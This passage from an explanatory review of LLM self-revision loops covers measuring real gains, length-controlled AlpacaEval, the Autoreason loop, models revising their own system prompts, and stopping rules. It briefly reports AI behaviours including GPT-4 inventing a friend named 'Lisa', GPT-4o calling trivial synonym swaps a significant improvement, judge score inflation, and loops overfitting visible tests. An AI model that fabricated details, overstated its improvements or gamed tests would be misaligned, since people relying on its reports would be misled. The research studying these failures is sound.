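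ASTRA is imperfect evidence for the claim because its loop searched for new information in every round. It shows that asking the same sources more questions may not produce anything useful. The 674 tickets were also probably harder than average, since their reports never passed the judge and easier tickets left the loop early.

Maths provides evidence against the claim. Even if Gemini marked Llama too generously in the twelve-version experiment, Lee and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4, working without feedback, improved by about 13 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems with definite answers. The same model gained only 0.8 points on their own benchmark. A closed loop can therefore correct errors, though on most kinds of problem it rarely does.

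### Revising a draft or starting again

When a second attempt does improve an answer, the draft may have had little to do with it. The model may simply have solved the problem again. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these possibilities by having a stronger model review a weaker model's answers. They compared four conditions, here for 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers:

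| Condition | Flash Lite, then GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini, then Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| Stronger model reviews the weaker model's answer | 79.3% | 87.4% |
| Stronger model alone | 76.3% | 89.9% |
| Stronger model reviews an empty answer | 74.7% | 90.4% |

The empty answer had the usual format, with generic reasons and an arbitrary letter. In the right-hand column, review raised accuracy by 54.1 points. This is the sum of 56.6 points from the stronger model's own ability, 0.5 from the review format, and −3.0 from the content of the draft. Asking Gemini Flash the question directly would have worked as well. In the other column, the draft may have helped a little (4.5 points), but this could be due to chance.

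In programming, by contrast, asking the stronger model to review an empty program instead of writing a solution directly raised its accuracy by 25.9 points in one pair of models and 42.9 in the other. Reviewing real drafts from the weaker model gave worse results than reviewing empty ones, because the reviewer kept the drafts' faulty structure. Ning and colleagues suggest that the empty program led the reviewer to produce a complete, runnable file.

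This result weighs against the claim that improvement needs new information, because the reviewer learned nothing new about the problem, yet its programs became much better when the prompt presented the task differently. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence, since the second model had abilities that the first lacked. Both results come from a single round of review, so they don't show what happens when a model revises its own work many times.

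When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles, a weaker reviewer did better on programming and most of the multiple-choice tests with a good draft than it did alone. The same was true in translation, where Qwen2.5-14B made DeepSeek's translation worse, but the result still scored 75.9, compared with 64.8 for Qwen's own translation.

For exam questions and programs, a strong model may do best to discard a weak draft and start again from the problem. Most personal writing doesn't allow this, because the draft is the only record of what the writer knows. A model can't write an applicant's essay without the applicant's own account, and GPT-4 invented a friend called Lisa when it lacked one.

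## Measuring real gains and deciding when to stop

Suppose a judge scores a report 6.0 before a revision loop and 7.5 after it. Some of the rise may be real improvement and some may be score inflation. Separating the two requires another measurement, usually an outcome check, a panel of blind readers or a statistical correction for length.

### Outcome checks

Style alone rarely inflates the result of an outcome check, since a program can't pass its tests by having well-phrased comments.

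Most texts have no such check. A condolence letter has no countable measure of success, and outcomes that can be counted are often rare. Suppose 10% of applicants get an interview with their original cover letters and 12% would with revised ones. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 3,800 letters of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

An outcome check also misses effects that aren't measured. For example, a harsher reminder about unpaid fees may bring in more money this month but lose the sender some customers next year.

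### Blind readers

Readers can judge nearly any text. Even when blinded to which version came last, those who know model-written prose well may guess from the style which one a model revised and mark it according to what they think of such revisions.

Readers also disagree with one another, and small gains disappear in the noise. A rough formula gives the number of texts a panel needs:

n ≈ (2.8 · σ / δ)²

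Here δ is the average gain to detect and σ is the standard deviation of that gain from text to text. The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% threshold. If the true gain is 0.2 points and σ is 1.5, the panel needs 441 texts. With 23 texts, the number of essays in Pan and colleagues' study, it could reliably detect only gains of about 0.9 points or more, so finding no gain with a panel that small wouldn't rule out a smaller one.

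### Correcting for length

The AlpacaEval benchmark compares chatbots by win rate. The tested chatbot and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested chatbot's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length can easily change a win rate. The baseline model had a win rate of 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

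Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The tested model is m, the baseline is b and the instruction is x. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The θ terms are each model's general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so each further hundred words counts for less. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

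After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term, as if both answers had the same length:

corrected win rate = 100 · average over x of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

In an invented example, two models are equally good, φ is 0.8 and model m's answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises m's win rate from 50% to about 65%.

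With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The correction also brought the ranking of chatbots closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Most revision loops use scores, which can be modeled with a simpler regression. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) models a judge's score as the sum of method, model and length effects, then sets the length effect to zero. A revision loop could use the round number in place of the method.

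### When the extra words carry content

Both regressions remove the effect of length, but a revision may lengthen a text by adding an example it needed. If the example is worth 0.5 points to readers and the regression subtracts 0.4 points for the added words, the corrected gain is only 0.1.

This objection has support. *One Bias After Another* reports earlier findings that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because its designers had found similar preferences in people. They added a correction when developers began to exploit length on the leaderboard.

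Extra length isn't reliably useful either. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies in which the later parts of long outputs contained more factual errors, and another in which longer descriptions contained no more invented detail than shorter ones, so the added text needs checking case by case.

The correction has another problem, which matters especially in revision loops. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the estimate is sound only if every model produces some long answers and some short ones. If a loop lengthens texts so much that every fifth-round version is longer than every original, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of revision. The paper suggests deliberately asking for shorter or longer answers.

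### Separating style from content

A more direct method varies content and style separately. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scoring for translations, does this for length by varying the amount of correct content and, separately, varying the wordiness while the content stays fixed.

Applying the same idea to a revised text requires four versions, including two hybrids that the loop never produced. One hybrid has the original content in the new style, and the other has the new content in the original style. All the scores in this table are invented.

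| Version | Judge | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Old content, old style (the original) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Old content, new style | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| New content, old style | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| New content, new style (the final version) | 7.5 | 6.2 |

The new style raises the judge's score by 1.1 with the old content and by 1.2 with the new, an average of 1.15. The new content raises it by 0.3 in the old style and by 0.4 in the new, an average of 0.35. The two averages add up to the full gain of 1.5. Averaging is necessary because making both changes raises the score by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate gains, and it splits that 0.1 evenly between style and content.

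Readers rate the new style 0.1 points lower and the new content 0.3 points higher in both comparisons. They therefore confirm only 0.2 points of the 1.5-point gain. The other 1.3 points are score inflation, and 1.25 of them come from style.

The design also accounts for length without a regression, because it counts words that add no content as style and useful examples as content, however long they are.

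### Whether content and style can be swapped cleanly

The four versions are harder to write than to name. Here is a sentence based on the invented library paragraph:

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| **Old content** | Late returns then fell from about 40 a week to 30, but the school holidays may explain some of the drop. | Weekly late returns subsequently declined from approximately 40 to 30, although the school holidays may account for part of this reduction. |
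| **New content** | Moving the desk cut late returns from about 40 a week to 30, so 25%. | Relocating the desk significantly reduced weekly late returns from approximately 40 to 30, a 25% decrease. |

A researcher can easily move the formal vocabulary from one row to the other, but not the assured tone, because the old content includes a "may" and deleting it would change the claim. The researcher has to decide in advance that hedges belong to content, so the measured effect of style leaves out changes in hedging, which are among the most important changes that rewriters make.

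If a language model writes the hybrids by swapping the style, it will probably change other things too, as Reber and colleagues found with their film reviews. It is also a poor choice for the old-style versions, because directly asking it to keep the author's voice removes only part of the drift. Having the original author add the new facts by hand is slower but safer. A second person can then list the claims in each version and check that the versions in each row make the same ones.

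Even a clean swap doesn't replace a fact-check, because readers might prefer the new content in the library example for its definite cause.

### Loops that can leave a text alone

Measuring the gain at the end of a rewriting loop doesn't prevent individual rewrites from making the text worse. Many loops always replace the old version with the new one, even when the old one was better.

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026), in *Autoreason*, built a loop that can choose to change nothing. Each round has five steps:

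1. A critic reads the current version, A, and lists its problems without proposing fixes.
2. A reviser sees the task, A and the criticism, and writes a new version, B.
3. A synthesiser receives A and B under random labels and combines the strongest parts of each into a third version, AB.
4. Three judges rank A, B and AB, which appear in random order. A judge's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1.
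5. The version with the most points becomes the next A, and A wins any tie.

The loop stops when A wins two rounds in a row. Each role is a new call to the model with no memory of earlier rounds, so the loop avoids the shared context that accompanied score inflation in the essays Pan and colleagues studied.

In a hypothetical round, one judge ranks A first and AB second, another ranks AB first and A second, and the third ranks AB first and B second. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, A gets 6 points, AB gets 8 and B gets 4. AB replaces A, the current text, even though one judge ranked A first.

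SHL0MS and Hermes Agent compared this with simpler loops on five business documents, such as a remote-work policy and a product launch plan. Claude Sonnet 4 played every role. The simpler loops each ran for 15 rounds, and a fresh panel of seven Sonnet judges ranked the results, with a maximum score of 35.

| Loop | Average points after one round | Average points at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Autoreason | 22.2 | 27.8 |
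| Critique, then revise | 28.4 | 22.4 |
| Harsh critic | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Conservative ("minimal improvements") | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| "Improve this document" | 17.8 | 12.2 |

Each loop's points are relative to the other loops in the same comparison, so a drop from one column to the other doesn't prove that a text got worse. Autoreason came third after one round and first at the end, which fits the idea that selection helps mostly by preventing damage in later rounds.

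Autoreason also used about six model calls per round, while the others used one or two. To even out the number of calls, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent ran the critique loop for 90 rounds on the product launch plan. In a comparison with a maximum of 21 points, the critique loop scored 16 after 15 rounds (2,225 words) and 11 after 90 rounds (2,433 words), and Autoreason scored 15 (1,539 words). On that task, stopping the critique loop early worked as well as using Autoreason.

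### What Autoreason's ablations can show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what the part contributes. These are the results for the launch plan:

| Variant | Rounds before stopping | Final length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24 | 1,432 |
| Without the synthesis | 2 | 907 |
| Without the separate revision | 3 | 1,607 |
| One judge | 7 | 1,589 |
| Three judges | 18 | 1,408 |
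| Seven judges | 6 | 1,565 |

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent conclude that the method needs both the revision and the synthesis, because when either is removed, the unchanged version wins almost at once. But the ablations measured only how long the loop ran and how many words it produced, not quality, so the 907-word version may have been better or worse than the 1,432-word one.

They also conclude that larger panels settle faster, but the difference between six rounds with seven judges and 18 with three could easily be chance. The full method uses three judges, so two of the rows describe the same set-up, yet one took 24 rounds and the other 18. In five repeat runs on this task, the method stopped after 6, 8, 14 and 17 rounds and once failed to stop within 30.

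To test whether length explained the wins, they cut every version of the launch plan to 1,465 words, the median, and compared them in pairs. Autoreason won 7–0 against three of the simpler loops and lost 1–6 to the conservative one. Truncation is a crude way to control for length, because the critique loop's text would have lost about a third of its words, including its ending, and Soumik's judges strongly preferred complete answers to cut ones. The conservative loop's win suggests that, at equal length, a few careful edits may beat many rounds of competition.

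With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 as writer, Autoreason scored 42 out of 42 on all three tasks tested. The simpler loops had shrunk some of Haiku's texts drastically, in one case from 205 words to 78. Autoreason's texts grew from 345 words to 476, from 331 to 407 and from 205 to 388. The judges may therefore have preferred them for their better content, their greater length or both, and the length-matched test covered only Sonnet 4's launch plan.

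The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused the opposite problem. When it designed a notification system, the unchanged version won only six of 50 rounds, and the final design came last in the final comparison. Requiring a challenger to win by at least two points made the loop stop after 15 rounds, but the result still ranked near the bottom. The loop did better when the task set limits. For a 500-word business pitch based on eight fixed facts, it stopped after ten rounds and came first. Its pitch was 632 words long and the critique loop's was 932, both over the limit.

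The paper is a preprint, available with its code and outputs in the original repository, Nous Research's autoreason project on GitHub. All the writing results are based on the preferences of Claude models, which also wrote most of the texts. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent have prepared blinded materials for human readers, covering five tasks and three methods, but the paper reports no results from them.

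### Models that revise their own instructions

Autoreason decides when to stop by counting votes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) instead let each model decide when to stop revising its own system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. Starting from an empty prompt, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, discarded it or declared that it had finished.

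He ran six models nine times each, three times under each of three instructions. One instruction set no goal, another asked the model to make itself happier, and the last asked it to create a better version of itself. A run normally ended after 20 versions if the model hadn't stopped. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs with no goal, but in only 7 of 18 when asked to create a better version of themselves.

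The choice of model mattered more than the instruction:

| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Drafts it discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |

Models that discarded more drafts generally stopped more often, though Gemini was an exception. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and the model still didn't stop. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run while its vocabulary kept changing. Between versions 49 and 50, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" became "Dynamic", and GPT-4o described the result as a significant improvement. These changes resemble the synonym swaps in the paraphrasing chains, except that GPT-4o gave a reason for each one.

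To check whether the changes helped, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests under the "better version" instruction. He generated an answer to each question under the old prompt and another under the new one. The same model then judged each pair blind, once in each order, and he counted a preference only if it was the same both times. Gemini was no longer available.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict changed with the order |
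|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1's prompts had grown from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge repeatedly preferred the shorter, more concrete answers from the older versions. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first change, which replaced an empty prompt with a written one. Of their six later changes, two helped, two hurt and two made no stable difference.

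Stroganov reads GPT-4o's row as evidence that the model's revisions changed nothing it could detect. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself after the swap half the time, and the chance of 20 contradictions in a row would be about one in a million. GPT-4o must have been choosing by position, so it might have missed a real difference between the answers. An outside judge or human readers could settle whether the answers differed.

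Stroganov notes this limit and the small number of runs. He also discloses that Claude helped write the paper, which matters because the Claude models performed best. The most useful finding for revision loops may be that none of the 631 notes and explanations from the six models mentioned that a difference between two versions might be random, and no model repeated a test to find out.

### Rules for stopping

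The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. It takes no extra work to apply and fits the evidence that most gains come early, but it gives a good draft as many rounds as a bad one.

Stopping when changes become small lets the number of rounds vary with the text. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule in a loop that revises proposals for telescope time. The loop stops when two successive drafts have a cosine similarity above 0.90 and the judge's score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. It requires both conditions because either could occur by chance. A rewriter sometimes makes only trivial edits in one round, and a judge sometimes gives the same score after a substantial rewrite.

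Their loop raised the proposals' acceptance rate by 66%, but the system's own reviewer decided which ones to accept. The rule also has the flaws of embedding similarity and of the judge. If the judge kept adding points for style, the loop would run to its limit.

Autoreason instead stops once the current version has survived a set number of challenges in a row. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent used 17 recorded runs to test how many consecutive wins to require. Stopping after one win was too early in 94% of runs, because a later version replaced the winner. Requiring three wins prevented 24% of runs from stopping, and requiring four prevented 47%. Requiring two wins stopped every run, after 3.9 rounds on average.

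That last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The five main tasks took 80 rounds in total, which alone would make the average over 17 runs 4.7, and one of the repeat runs never stopped. A direct comparison better supports the case for two wins. On the launch plan, six of seven judges preferred the version from round 15, where the rule would have stopped, to the version from round 25.

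Another approach is to train models to decide, while writing, whether, when and how to revise, as Han and colleagues did in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. After this training, the small model Qwen3-8B was 8.2% more accurate than with ordinary generation and used 41.6% fewer tokens. Accuracy can only be measured on tasks with right answers, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn when to leave an essay alone.

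### When a test becomes the target

Any test used to choose between versions also shapes what the loop produces. Autoreason's programming experiments show this most clearly. The loop revised its solutions to 150 problems using one set of tests, while the researchers kept a second set hidden until the end. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Autoreason passed the visible tests on 75% of the problems, compared with 71% for the best of several independent attempts. Both passed the hidden tests on 60%, so the four-point gain did not carry over.

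Length-controlled scores can be gamed too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left whole only those that were much better than the others and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The corrected win rate was 25.9%, although the judge had preferred the model's answers only 3.7% of the time. With a penalty on large length effects, the corrected rate was still 12.2%.

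Even with blind readers, stopping at the first statistically significant gain makes a false alarm more likely. If a new panel checks a text after each of five rounds and no revision helps, the chance rises from 5% to about 23%.

The usual protection is to keep one test out of the loop and use it once. The programming experiments did this with the hidden tests. The writing experiments used a fresh panel for the final ranking, but its judges were Claude models like those that had picked each round's winner. They hadn't seen the earlier versions, but they probably had the same preferences as the earlier judges.
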